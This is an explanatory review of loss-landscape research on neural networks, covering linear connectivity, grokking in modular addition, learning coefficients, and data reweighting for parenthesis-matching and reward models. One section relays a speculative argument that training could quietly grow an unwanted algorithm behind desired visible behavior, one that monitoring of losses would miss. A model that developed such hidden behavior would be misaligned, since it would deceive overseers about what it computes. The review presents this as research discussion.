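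A barrier can exist even if the hidden units compute the same intermediate results. Suppose that two networks, each with three ReLU units, learn to output their input and that the training inputs are 1 and −1:

| Network | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two units for positive inputs | 1, 1, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 |
| Two units for negative inputs | 1, −1, −1 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 |

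Both networks compute the positive and negative parts of the input and combine them in the same way. They differ only in which part they compute twice. Halfway along the straight line between their weights, the middle unit's weights are zero and the output is 0.75x, so the loss is 1/16. No reordering or positive rescaling of the units makes the loss zero along the whole line.

These networks are artificial, and the conjecture is mainly about solutions that SGD finds. The fine-tuning experiments on images fit it well, but a result with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, fits less well. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, the barriers between fine-tuned RoBERTa models were about as large as those between BERT models, but the RoBERTa models formed no clear clusters and did much better on the shared-word test. So the size of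 a barrier alone does not show that two models use clearly different strategies.

### Does a straight path imply the same mechanism?

Lubana and colleagues support their conjecture with a theorem about the converse. If two networks rely on attributes of different complexity, no reordering of their hidden units gives a straight low-loss path between them. The theorem does not show that a barrier between two networks implies that they rely on different attributes.

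The theorem covers a ReLU network with one hidden layer, equal and fixed outgoing weights, and zero training loss. An attribute has complexity 0 if a single threshold separates the two classes. At higher complexity, the classes alternate in bands, so the network needs several thresholds. The proof has two main steps:

1. If the loss is zero along the whole line, matching units must be active on the same training examples at both ends. Otherwise the output would change when a unit switched on or off, as in the example with the larger of two numbers.
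2. Networks that rely on attributes of different complexity cannot have matching patterns of activity.

The second step assumes that the attribute's complexity fixes the fraction of examples on which each unit is active. This may not hold for trained units, so the step is more of a heuristic than a proof.

Lubana and colleagues also tested the claim on networks with 512 hidden units, using artificial data with two attributes, of complexity 0 and 4. When both attributes indicated the class, the trained networks used only the simpler one, and a straight low-loss path joined them to networks trained on that attribute alone. Two networks that used the complex attribute were also linearly connected after their hidden units were reordered, but networks that used different attributes were not. This experiment is better evidence that the mechanism matters than the lack of straight low-loss paths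 between ResNets, because it includes pairs with the same mechanism.

A straight path can join different mechanisms if they are equally complex. For example, consider a model without a hidden layer, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is again the background and x₂ the shape. The settings (1, 0) and (0, 1) rely on different attributes, but the training loss is zero everywhere on the line between them. In the network abx₁ + cdx₂, the same two functions have a barrier of 1/4 between them. The barrier therefore depends on both the functions and how the architecture represents them.

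Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception for linear models but expect it to matter little in practice. They argue that SGD would learn all equally simple attributes together, so separate runs would not rely on different ones.

Behavior can change within a cluster of BERT models. On the straight line between two models that used the word-overlap shortcut, the loss on the shared-word test was much lower in the middle than at the ends. Accuracy did not consistently improve, so the lower loss may have come mostly from less confidence in wrong answers.

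In preliminary experiments, Lanzillotta and Hofmann found a similar effect in small digit classifiers. Like Frankle and colleagues, they compared pairs of copies that shared their early training. For most of the 31 pairs, the training loss stayed low on the straight line between the copies. The outputs varied along the line, more visibly on test images, even though the test loss and error were stable. Independently trained pairs had much larger barriers.

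Starting from zero loss, small changes in the outputs barely raise the squared loss. An output change of 0.03, for example, raises it by only 0.0009. On test images, where the loss is not zero, errors can also grow on some images and shrink on others while the average stays the same. The function can therefore change along a straight path of low training loss, especially on inputs outside the training data.

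The copies may still have used the same algorithm. Their hidden units kept the same on or off state along the line much more often than those of independently trained networks. Copies of a convolutional network also shared about 60% of their flat directions if they separated after 50 passes through the data, and 75% if they separated after 250. These measurements suggest that the copies shared much of their internal structure, even though their outputs varied.

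### An algorithm or a pattern of generalization?

Mechanistic similarity describes which attributes affect a network's performance but not how the network uses them. For example, two networks of the form abx₁ + cdx₂ both fit the training data if one has ab = −1 and cd = 2 and the other has ab = 2 and cd = −1. Randomizing either attribute raises the loss of both networks, so they count as mechanistically similar. But they give opposite answers for every object on the wrong background, because one network outputs three times the shape and the other outputs minus three times the shape.

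The result also depends on which interventions researchers try. If two networks both ignore the background, but one recognizes objects by texture and the other by outline, they would count as similar unless the researchers varied texture and outline separately. Networks that compute the same function always count as similar, even if they reach the answer by different steps.

The tests on BERT have the same limits. They show which sentence pairs the models get wrong, and the researchers inferred a strategy from the pattern of errors without tracing it through the models' internal computations.

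Both studies therefore identify patterns of generalization. Two networks that respond differently to a test cannot compute the same thing on every input, but two that respond the same way could still be using different algorithms. To find out whether they are, researchers need to examine the computation itself, which they have done in detail for small networks trained on modular addition.

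## What does learning modular addition show about basins and algorithms?

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12. Because researchers have worked out in detail how small trained networks compute it, they can check whether a network that changes its algorithm during training also changes basins.

### Grokking

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with about 227,000 parameters to add numbers modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy stayed low for about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, before rising to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this late jump, called grokking, in 2022.

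Grokking depends on regularization and the amount of training data. These networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization, and weaker weight decay made the delay much longer. With enough data, training and test loss fall together and there is no delay. With too little, the network may not generalize at all before training ends. Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, trained 16 networks on each of three shares of the pairs, for up to 40,000 epochs. None grokked with 25% of the pairs, 11 did with 30% and all 16 did with 40%, although the random choice of training pairs could also have contributed.

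### The trigonometric algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds numbers by rotating points around circles:

1. The network represents a and b as points on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113, so its coordinates are cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa).
2. The attention heads and hidden units combine these coordinates into those of the sum, using identities such as cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb).
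3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct.
4. The output layer adds up these values over all the frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

A single frequency would barely separate the right answer, which would score 1, from the runner-up, which would score 0.998. The network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the runner-up about 2.6, because no wrong answer scores high at every frequency.

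The evidence for this algorithm is strong. Waves at the five frequencies explain 95% of the variance in the output scores, and removing all other frequencies from the output lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the five frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

### From memorization to the general circuit

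A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular computation. Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the final circuit used, they could look for them in earlier copies of the network. They defined two progress measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output. It is low if the general circuit can solve the task alone.
- **Excluded loss** is the training loss when only the key frequencies are missing. It is low if memorization is enough to fit the training data.

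These measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the training loss hardly changes, but the network increasingly uses the general circuit, even for the training pairs. The sum of squared weights falls at the same time, which suggests that weight decay drives the change. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the remaining memorization as noise that interferes with the general circuit. Test accuracy jumps when cleanup removes this noise, long after the general circuit has formed.

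A variant of the two-unit network shows how a gradual change can cause a sudden jump. Its output is abx₁ + 2cdx₂. In the training data, x₁ and x₂ both equal the label, which is 1 or −1, but in the test data x₁ always has the wrong sign. The first unit represents memorization, and the second represents the general circuit, which needs smaller weights for the same output.

If the first unit contributes a share p = ab of the output and the second contributes the rest, 2cd = 1 − p, the training loss is zero for every p. On a test input with the label 1, the output is 1 − 2p, so all the test answers become correct at once when p falls below 1/2. With a = b and c = d, the sum of squared weights is 1 + p, so weight decay slowly pushes p down. If its strength λ is small and the second unit's share starts at a tiny value ε, gradient flow reaches p = 1/2 after a time of about ln(2/ε)/(4λ), so halving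 the weight decay doubles the delay.

*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) derives a similar logarithmic formula for another solvable model. In that model, weight decay shrinks a component of the weights that affects test predictions but not training predictions. Enlarging this component postpones grokking by a predictable number of steps. The formula was exact in that model, and modular addition provided a first test of it in a nonlinear network.

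### Does the network wander into another basin?

In a common picture of grokking, the network first reaches the basin of a memorizing algorithm, then wanders along the bottom until it finds the basin of the general algorithm by chance. *How to explain grokking* (2024) presents a version of this in which the network takes a random walk along the zero-loss set from narrow ravines into a wide valley. A random walk takes roughly the square of the number of steps a direct route would, which would explain why memorization took about 10³ steps and grokking about 10⁶ in the simulations.

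*Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*, a LessWrong post, uses the results of Nanda and colleagues to argue against this picture. The general circuit grows while memorization still determines almost all of the output, so the network does not finish learning one algorithm before it starts learning another. The post suggests imagining the sum of two basins, one for each algorithm. An observer would mostly notice the wider basin, but in a space with many dimensions, gradient descent can move down both at once.

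The post describes the general circuit as forming from about the start of training, which is too early. Nanda and colleagues found that the network did not use the final frequencies during the first 1,400 epochs. The post's main point still holds, because the circuit formed over the next 8,000 epochs, before the sudden drop in test loss.

Another problem for the random-walk explanation is that Nanda and colleagues' network grokked without batch noise to make it wander, since they used all the training pairs at every step. Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, measured the movement directly in a transformer that learned x² + y modulo 67. They also used all the training pairs at every step, but added a small amount of noise to the weights. The path's estimated fractal dimension, which is 1 for a straight path and 2 for a random walk, fell to about 1 once the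 network had memorized the training data and stayed there until after it had generalized. This shows that grokking does not need a random walk, but because the added noise was so small, randomness could still play a larger role in ordinary SGD.

In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), Opus and Lu changed the weight decay for 500 epochs at different points before the network generalized. They found that the size of the change consistently affected when the network generalized. The barriers in test loss between the altered copies and the original run shrank toward zero.

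### The commenter's reply

A commenter on the post replied that these findings are compatible with the basin picture, provided that all the points in a basin run exactly the same algorithm, up to symmetry. On this view, a network that memorizes the training data but also contains part of a general circuit is running a third algorithm, so it has already left the memorizing basin. Each new piece of circuitry moves it into another basin. After the training loss levels off, the network passes through dozens of basins or more before grokking ends and it settles in the broadest one.

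This reply can be tested. If it is right, adding unnecessary circuitry to the finished network should move it to a narrower basin, because the extra circuitry constrains the parameters further. Networks with a mixture of circuits should therefore have a higher learning coefficient, meaning that their low-loss volume shrinks faster as the permitted loss falls.

Much of the dispute is about the word "basin". In the small example, the path from p = 1 to p = 0 has zero loss throughout, so it stays within one connected basin. The loss on the straight line between its ends reaches 1/4, so the two ends are in different straight-line basins. No symmetry turns one value of p into another, so under the commenter's strict definition every value of p is a separate basin. The post's and the commenter's descriptions both fit this path, because the post means the low-loss region that would be visible in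 a plot, while the commenter means a shared-computation basin.

The strict definition makes basins hard to count. Since p changes continuously, the network in the example crosses infinitely many basins, with no ridge between one and the next. Another reader asked whether the smooth curve of excluded loss contradicted the claim about dozens of basins. The commenter said it didn't, because the network adds or removes circuitry all along the curve. But if every change in the computation counts as a new basin, no smooth curve of excluded loss could contradict the claim.

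The commenter also suggested that a basin might be a convex subset, but this does not give clear boundaries either. We can divide the path in the example into ten steps so that the loss along the straight line between the ends of each step never exceeds 0.00004.

The commenter's account and the post's still differ on what determines where training ends. The commenter expects the network to settle in the largest basin. In the post's account, the network builds whatever circuits the gradient favors, even if another basin dominates the visible landscape. Modular addition is a poor test of this difference because the general algorithm seems to have both advantages. It needs smaller weights, and later studies suggest it also fills more volume.

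### The basin-selection account

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, describe grokking as a move from a memorizing basin with a high learning coefficient to a generalizing one with a lower coefficient. Their networks have one hidden layer and square each hidden unit's input. For addition modulo 53, they estimated the coefficient throughout training, using only training data and averaging over 100 runs. The estimate rose to a peak while test accuracy was still low, then fell as test accuracy increased.

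This fits the commenter's prediction. So does the finding in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) that a network's complexity, measured by how far its weights can be compressed, rises and then falls during grokking. But neither result shows that the network jumps between two separate basins. If the network simply switched from a high coefficient to a low one, we might expect its complexity to plateau and then drop. A peak in between makes more sense if the network temporarily contains both circuits.

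The case for a falling coefficient rests on the measurements, because the theory in the same paper provides weaker support. Its formulas seem to rank the basins in the wrong order. For K hidden units and modulus p, the coefficient is at most pK/2 for memorization and K(3p − 1)/2 for the late, generalizing solution. With the experiment's values of K = 1,024 and p = 53, these bounds are 27,136 and 80,896. They are not directly comparable, because the memorization formula treats the hidden layer's weights as fixed. Cullen and colleagues note that the generalization bound would be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer hidden units, but the network would have to use no more than about a third of them to reverse the order.

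The measurements also show that curvature can't replace the learning coefficient. The Hessian's trace rose and fell with the coefficient during grokking, but then began to rise again while the coefficient kept falling. Cullen and colleagues suggest that continued weight decay simplified the network while making the loss steeper in the directions that still affected it. They acknowledge that their theory describes which basin Bayesian learning favors, not how SGD reaches it.

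### Grokking as glass relaxation

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares memorization to the rapid cooling that forms glass, and later generalization to the glass slowly settling into a more stable state. To test the analogy, the researchers used a version of the Wang–Landau method to estimate the volume of a one-layer transformer's parameter space at each combination of training loss and test accuracy.

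For x + y and x² + y modulo 67, the states with the most volume at low training loss generalized well. Volume did not dip between the memorizing and generalizing states, and the training loss did not need to rise between them. The researchers conclude that grokking is slow because the gradients are tiny once the network fits the training data, not because the network has to cross a barrier. For x³ + xy² + y, which the network could not learn by ordinary training, even the states with the most volume failed to generalize.

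These results support the commenter's expectation that training ends in a large region, but they do not show that it ends there because the region is large. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without regularization, even though removing weight decay does not change the volume of the solutions. But the glass researchers built an optimizer that explores high-volume regions, and it solved modular addition in about 2,000 steps without weight decay. In this run, the size of the weights grew to about 175, whereas the usual way to prevent grokking in this network holds it at 30. Small weights are therefore not necessary for generalization, and the choice of optimizer affects whether volume or weight decay matters more.

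The volume estimates also don't show how the solutions are connected. They group together all networks with similar training loss and test accuracy. Two neighboring groups could both be large but have only a narrow connection, or none, so the absence of a dip in volume does not prove there is an easy path.

Chan and colleagues tested the glass account by training slightly disturbed copies of a network. Copies that split off at the start of training drifted apart at first. Their similarity then held roughly steady while the network relied on memorization, and fell again around the time it generalized. Copies that split off later stayed nearly identical for much longer. Glass ages in a similar way, responding less to disturbances the longer it has settled. Randomly swapping 1% of the weights within each layer whenever the training path became nearly straight made the network generalize sooner,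 so random exploration can speed up grokking, although the network also generalizes without it.

### The clock and the pizza

Counting basins by algorithm also requires a way to tell whether two algorithms are the same. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported two algorithms for modular addition. The "clock" is the one that Nanda and colleagues described, in which the network multiplies coordinates to add two angles. The "pizza" takes a different route, which *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out step by step:

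1. The network places a and b on a circle, as before.
2. It averages the two points. Their midpoint lies in the direction of half the sum, or directly opposite.
3. The hidden units double the angle of the midpoint, which gives the direction of a + b in both cases.
4. The output layer compares this direction with each possible answer.

On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, and doubling that angle gives 8, their sum. But 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is at the center and has no direction. The pizza algorithm's output scores contain the factor |cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)|, which is small when the two points are nearly opposite, so the network then has to rely on other frequencies. The clock algorithm's scores do not depend on a − b.

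Networks with ordinary trainable attention appeared to learn the clock algorithm, and those with constant attention, which averages the two inputs, appeared to learn the pizza algorithm. The transition between the two algorithms was gradual enough to suggest that hybrids exist.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues later disputed this distinction in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They grouped hidden units by frequency and examined each group as a whole. The input to a typical unit is the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. If the two waves have the same phase (they line up), the group as a whole represents only the sum of the two points, as in the pizza. If the phases are independent, the group represents both points separately. The group does not represent the clock's point for a + b at this stage in either case.

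With either kind of attention, the phases mostly lined up across hundreds of trained networks. A published network that was thought to use the clock also had the pizza's geometry, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation within a group of units. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both kinds of network run the same algorithm, and that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. They trained their own networks on 90% of the pairs, so these results may not carry over fully to networks that grok. They also report that *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found a single method in several architectures. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and combining the frequencies identifies the right one.

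Networks that share an algorithm in this broad sense can still be in different shared-computation basins. There are 56 frequencies modulo 113, so a network that needs five could use any of about 3.8 million combinations. Reordering or rescaling hidden units cannot turn one combination into another. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) makes the general point that many circuits can implement the same algorithm. A basin in the commenter's sense therefore corresponds to one detailed implementation, and what researchers usually call an algorithm covers a huge number of them.

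### A speculative lesson for alignment

The LessWrong writer draws a lesson for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The writer argues that shaping the loss landscape to give an algorithm with the desired behavior a very large basin may not keep training in that basin if another algorithm could achieve a lower loss. Training might build the second algorithm gradually while the first still determines the visible behavior, and researchers examining the network might mistake the growing circuit for noise.

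This is speculation, as the writer acknowledges. In modular addition, the second algorithm gives the right answers and replaces one that only works on the training data. No experiment described here shows a harmful algorithm growing behind a desirable one. The second algorithm also fits the training data with smaller weights, and an unwanted algorithm would need some comparable advantage. The writer is also unsure whether the result extends to large language models, which do not have enough parameters to fit all their training data.

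The worry about detection has somewhat better support. Nanda and colleagues could measure the early circuit only because they had already reverse-engineered the finished network and knew which five frequencies to look for. They had no general way to predict when the jump would come. Someone watching only training and test loss would have seen almost no change during the 8,000 epochs when the circuit was forming.

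## Can basin geometry predict or change which algorithm is learned?

In modular addition, most networks that generalized seem to have learned much the same algorithm. Matching parentheses is a better test of whether geometry determines which algorithm is learned, because networks from separate training runs learn different rules from the same data.

### Two rules that fit the same data

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested, as `(())()` is. Two rules give the right answer on all the training data. The counting rule accepts a sequence if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones.

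The rules disagree only on sequences such as `())(`, which has two of each kind but closes one too early. Li and colleagues excluded these sequences from training and used 1,000 of them as a test. A network that follows the nesting rule rejects them all and scores 100%, while a network that follows the counting rule accepts them all and scores 0%. All 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on new sequences of the kinds in the training data, but they differed widely on the excluded ones:

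| Layers | Networks | Exactly 0% (counting) | At least 90% (nesting) | About 55% (first symbol) | None of these |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 | 18 | 11 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 75 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 | 0 | 72 |

The 18 networks in the fifth column accept an excluded sequence if it starts with an opening parenthesis. This shortcut would fail on the training data, so these networks must use another method there. Li and colleagues suspect the shortcut is left over from early training. The shortcut appeared only in networks trained without weight decay.

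More than half the networks fit none of these definitions, and only three followed the nesting rule perfectly. Many of the deeper networks gave mixed answers, although Li and colleagues describe the networks as clustering around distinct rules.

Depth and weight decay had the largest effects. Weight decay favored counting in networks with one or three layers and nesting in networks with two layers. The number of attention heads made no significant difference. Changing only the random starting weights or only the random order of the training data could also change a network's score on the excluded sequences by more than 90 percentage points.

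Li and colleagues could partly predict a network's rule from its attention patterns on ordinary data. They looked for heads that distinguish the positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% rejected most of the excluded sequences, though 32% of the networks that rejected most of them lacked one. They then tested predictions for networks trained with an unfamiliar combination of depth and weight decay. In 73% of comparisons, predictions that used the heads ranked a network near the nesting rule above one that was not. Predictions that used only the training settings did so in 54% of comparisons, and chance would give 50%.

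The presence of some of these heads predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule, even though the heads did not help carry it out. When the researchers made attention uniform, networks with one type of head became better at rejecting the excluded sequences.

### Measuring how an example affects each solution

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to control which rule a network learns by changing its training data. They start from Watanabe's free-energy formula, which implies that if two solutions have equal loss, Bayesian learning with enough data favors the one with the lower learning coefficient. If extra copies of an example raise the coefficient at nesting solutions but not at counting solutions, adding them should make counting more common.

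To find such examples, they sample networks near a trained one with the same noisy method that estimates the learning coefficient. For each sampled network, they record its average loss L and its loss ℓₓ on one example x. The susceptibility of the solution to that example is

χₓ = −Cov(L, ℓₓ − L),

where Cov is the covariance across the sampled networks. Up to a constant factor, χₓ is the rate at which the expected loss near the solution changes as x gains weight in the data. For instance, suppose half the sampled networks have an average loss of 0.1 and a loss of 0.1 on x, while the other half have an average loss of 0.3 and a loss of 0.5 on x. Giving x more weight makes the second group less likely, so the expected loss falls. The susceptibility here is −0.01.

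The estimated learning coefficient is proportional to the expected excess loss, so Wang and Murfet take an example's positive susceptibility to mean that giving it more weight raises the coefficient. Patterning reverses this calculation by starting with a desired change in the coefficients and finding the smallest change in the example weights that should produce it. For two solutions whose susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equal in overall size, the best change in each example's weight is proportional to the difference between its two susceptibilities.

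Wang and Murfet measured 1,024 training examples at the three networks closest to nesting and the three closest to counting, chosen from 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The examples with the largest differences included two recognizable types:

- "Almost nested" sequences, such as `(())))`, would be correct without two extra closing parentheses at the end. Their susceptibility was higher at nesting solutions.
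- "Almost equal" sequences, such as `)))(`, have two more parentheses of one kind than of the other. The closing parentheses are ahead for at least as much of the sequence as the opening ones. Their susceptibility was higher at counting solutions.

Wang and Murfet used some judgment in choosing the second type. The most extreme examples at that end were correct sequences with no obvious pattern, so they chose the incorrect sequences, which were nearly as extreme.

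### Retraining on the modified data

The original data had 100,000 correct and 100,000 incorrect sequences. For one new dataset, Wang and Murfet removed 36,600 of the incorrect ones and added two copies each of 18,300 almost nested sequences. For the other, they removed 67,100 and added four copies each of about 19,000 almost equal sequences. They trained 100 networks on each dataset, and also measured how the new data changed the estimated coefficients of 15 existing networks:

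| Training data | Intended change in the coefficients | Measured change | Mean accuracy on excluded sequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| Almost nested added | Higher at nesting solutions | Higher at nesting, about the same at counting | 0.004 |
| Almost equal added | Higher at counting solutions | Lower at both, especially nesting | 0.497 |

All 100 networks trained with the almost nested sequences learned to count. This is a large effect, especially since both rules label the added sequences the same way, so the training data still contained no example that directly showed which rule was right.

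The almost equal sequences made nesting more common, as intended, but not by raising the coefficient at counting solutions. Wang and Murfet point out that the relative change still favored nesting. They suggest that the prediction failed because the calculation assumes tiny changes to the data, and the real changes were large. In addition, the susceptibility used for the prediction tracks the loss on the original data, whereas the new coefficients used to check it describe the loss on the new data.

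### Did the coefficients cause the change?

The experiment tests whether changing the coefficients changes the outcome, not whether the original coefficients could have predicted the original mix of rules. Such a prediction would be difficult. If the coefficients alone determined the Bayesian odds, a two-to-one split with 200,000 training examples would require a difference of only about 0.06 between them, which is probably too small to measure. The two solutions would also need almost exactly equal training losses, because a loss difference of 0.0001 would outweigh a coefficient difference of 1.6.

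The new data might instead have changed how easily gradient descent learns each rule. In an almost nested sequence, the nesting rule fails only at the last two positions, so a network that checks for violations has few to detect. In an almost equal sequence, closing parentheses often outnumber the opening ones before them for much of the sequence, so the same network has many violations to detect. But the total numbers of opening and closing parentheses differ by only two, so a network that compares these totals has to count precisely. Someone who knew both rules might have predicted these effects without measuring any susceptibilities.

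Both datasets also lost many ordinary incorrect sequences and gained repeated ones. To separate these effects from geometry, researchers could train networks on data with as much removal and repetition, but remove and repeat examples that have little effect on the coefficients. They could also compare patterning with hand-picking examples that look difficult for one of the rules.

The estimates may not measure the true learning coefficient. If a solution fits every example exactly, changing the weight of each example by a factor of at most two changes the loss anywhere near the solution by at most the same factor. This can alter the constant in the volume formula but not the exponent, so the true learning coefficient stays the same. Both types of added sequence already occur in the distribution that produced the original data, so adding more of them mainly reweights the examples in this way.

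The estimate can still change because the sampler works at a fixed scale and pulls the weights back toward the solution. With Wang and Murfet's settings, a direction with curvature 5 adds 0.25 to the estimate and one with curvature 10 adds 0.33, although the true contribution is 1/2 in both cases. The increase at nesting solutions could therefore reflect greater curvature, which would still be a geometric effect but not a change in the exponent.

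The explanation also assumes that SGD finds the solutions that the Bayesian posterior favors. Wang and Murfet describe this as a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support, and see their results as further evidence for it. But the order of the training data does not affect the posterior, and Li and colleagues found that it could strongly affect which rule a network learned. So the posterior could at best predict how often each rule appears across many runs.

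Another problem is that Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities after training had finished, although training may settle on a rule much earlier. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) also points out that susceptibilities are averages over samples around the current weights and do not measure what happens when training continues.

### Choosing data for other tasks

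Susceptibilities have also helped researchers choose training data for tasks without two known solutions. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on 16 × 16 grids in which a connected cluster of occupied cells reaches from bottom to top. They measured susceptibilities using only the cells that must be occupied for such a cluster to exist. The results suggested that the network would learn this property better from grids with a lower density of occupied cells. When they retrained it with more low-density grids, it learned more quickly to generate connected clusters.

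In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train a language model. Many reward models favor long or heavily formatted answers, even when a plainer answer is better. The researchers calculated new weights for 74,508 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then retrained the model.

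Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on a test where style points toward the wrong answer, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where style points toward the right answer. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The researchers calculated the weights from losses on the same benchmark, so this was not an independent test. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on a second benchmark, which they had looked at when choosing their settings.

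Reweighting the training pairs also made the model much worse at preferring a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal. Accuracy on the easy version of that test fell by 44.1 points. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long. Resetting the weights of these pairs to 1 reduced the drop to 13.3 points. A practical advantage of changing the data instead of the network is that researchers can inspect the examples responsible for a side effect.

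This experiment targeted benchmark losses, not learning coefficients. The results therefore support using samples around a trained network to choose data, but they do not show that training selects solutions with lower coefficients. The changes to the data weights were also far too large for the linear theory to guarantee the outcome. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 data-center chips, but the same data weights worked about as well on two other models in the same family, with 2 and 27 billion parameters. On a model from another family, the gain was only 2.8 points.

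Influence functions, a related method, estimate how individual training examples affect a model's behavior, but their predictions are not always reliable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) used them while fine-tuning four language models and measured how often the models declined to answer. Giving examples more or less weight did not reliably move this rate in the predicted direction, and changing the strength of the reweighting did not fix this.

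### Reading circuits from local geometry

Researchers can also look for circuits in a trained network by studying the loss landscape around it. The idea is that a circuit affects which weight changes raise the loss and which ones other parts of the network can compensate for. Wang and Murfet vary the weights in one attention head of a language model, hold all other weights fixed, and measure how the loss responds. Repeating this for every head gives each token a list of numbers called susceptibilities, one per head.

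They used a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. Its induction circuit continues patterns that appeared earlier in a text. For example, if "cat" followed "the" before, the circuit raises the probability of "cat" after the next "the". The largest pattern of variation in the susceptibilities accounted for about 96% of the variance. The second accounted for only 2.2%, but it separated tokens that continue a repeated sequence from other tokens, and heads in the induction circuit from other heads.

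Wang and Murfet then changed how much the tokens most strongly associated with this second pattern counted during training:

| Weight of the selected tokens | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Almost no induction heads formed |
| 1 | Usually one induction head, sometimes two |
| 2 | The circuit formed earlier |
| 4 | The circuit formed earlier, often with three induction heads |

The experiment shows that the susceptibilities identified tokens that matter for the circuit. It is weaker evidence about basins, because removing repeated sequences from training should prevent a network from learning to continue them regardless of the landscape's shape. The second pattern also does not isolate the circuit, since it contrasts repeated sequences with word endings and the induction heads with the rest of the network. Finding the tokens took about 500 times as much computation as training the small model.

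Researchers can also test this approach by checking whether it finds the same structures as other methods. Wang and Murfet cite a study that grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in a 14-million-parameter language model. Half of the groups matched features that a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting a network's activity into recurring parts, had found in a related 70-million-parameter model. Levine cites work that used related estimators to find tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-parameter language model. To show that a network uses such a structure, researchers would need to change the structure and observe the effect.

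### Stages of training

Changes in the learning coefficient during training can also show when a network reorganizes. Levine writes that the estimated coefficient jumps suddenly as new internal structures form, but notes that researchers have tested this mainly on fairly small networks and that the validation is preliminary.

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, followed a one-layer transformer with two attention heads as it learned to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. They found three stages:

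1. The loss fell quickly and the estimated coefficient rose.
2. Both leveled off. The two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers into the sorted list.
3. The coefficient fell as the heads divided the numbers between them, so that each handled separate ranges.

The heads also divided the numbers when the researchers trained without weight decay. The fall in the coefficient suggests that this division is simpler than the overlapping arrangement, in the sense that the weights need less precision.

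Urdshals and Urdshals used the coefficient to help define the stages, so some agreement between the two was guaranteed. But plots of the heads' weights independently showed the same reorganization. The plots were also needed to identify the change, because a fall in the coefficient does not show that two heads have divided up a list of numbers.

The model developed different internal structures for the same task depending on the spacing of the numbers in its training data. With uniformly drawn numbers, neighbors in the sorted lists were about 4.7 apart on average. When the researchers favored lists with closer numbers, so that the average gap was about 2.2, the network first divided the numbers between its heads, as before. One head then gradually changed roles and began to suppress the other's copying.

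The theory is also incomplete for training that happens in stages. Deep linear networks learn one component of the target at a time, and their loss can plateau near a saddle before dropping again. The local learning coefficient is not defined at a saddle, because some nearby settings have a lower loss, so the usual low-loss volume does not shrink to zero. An estimator can still produce a number there, but Levine lists what it should estimate as an open problem.

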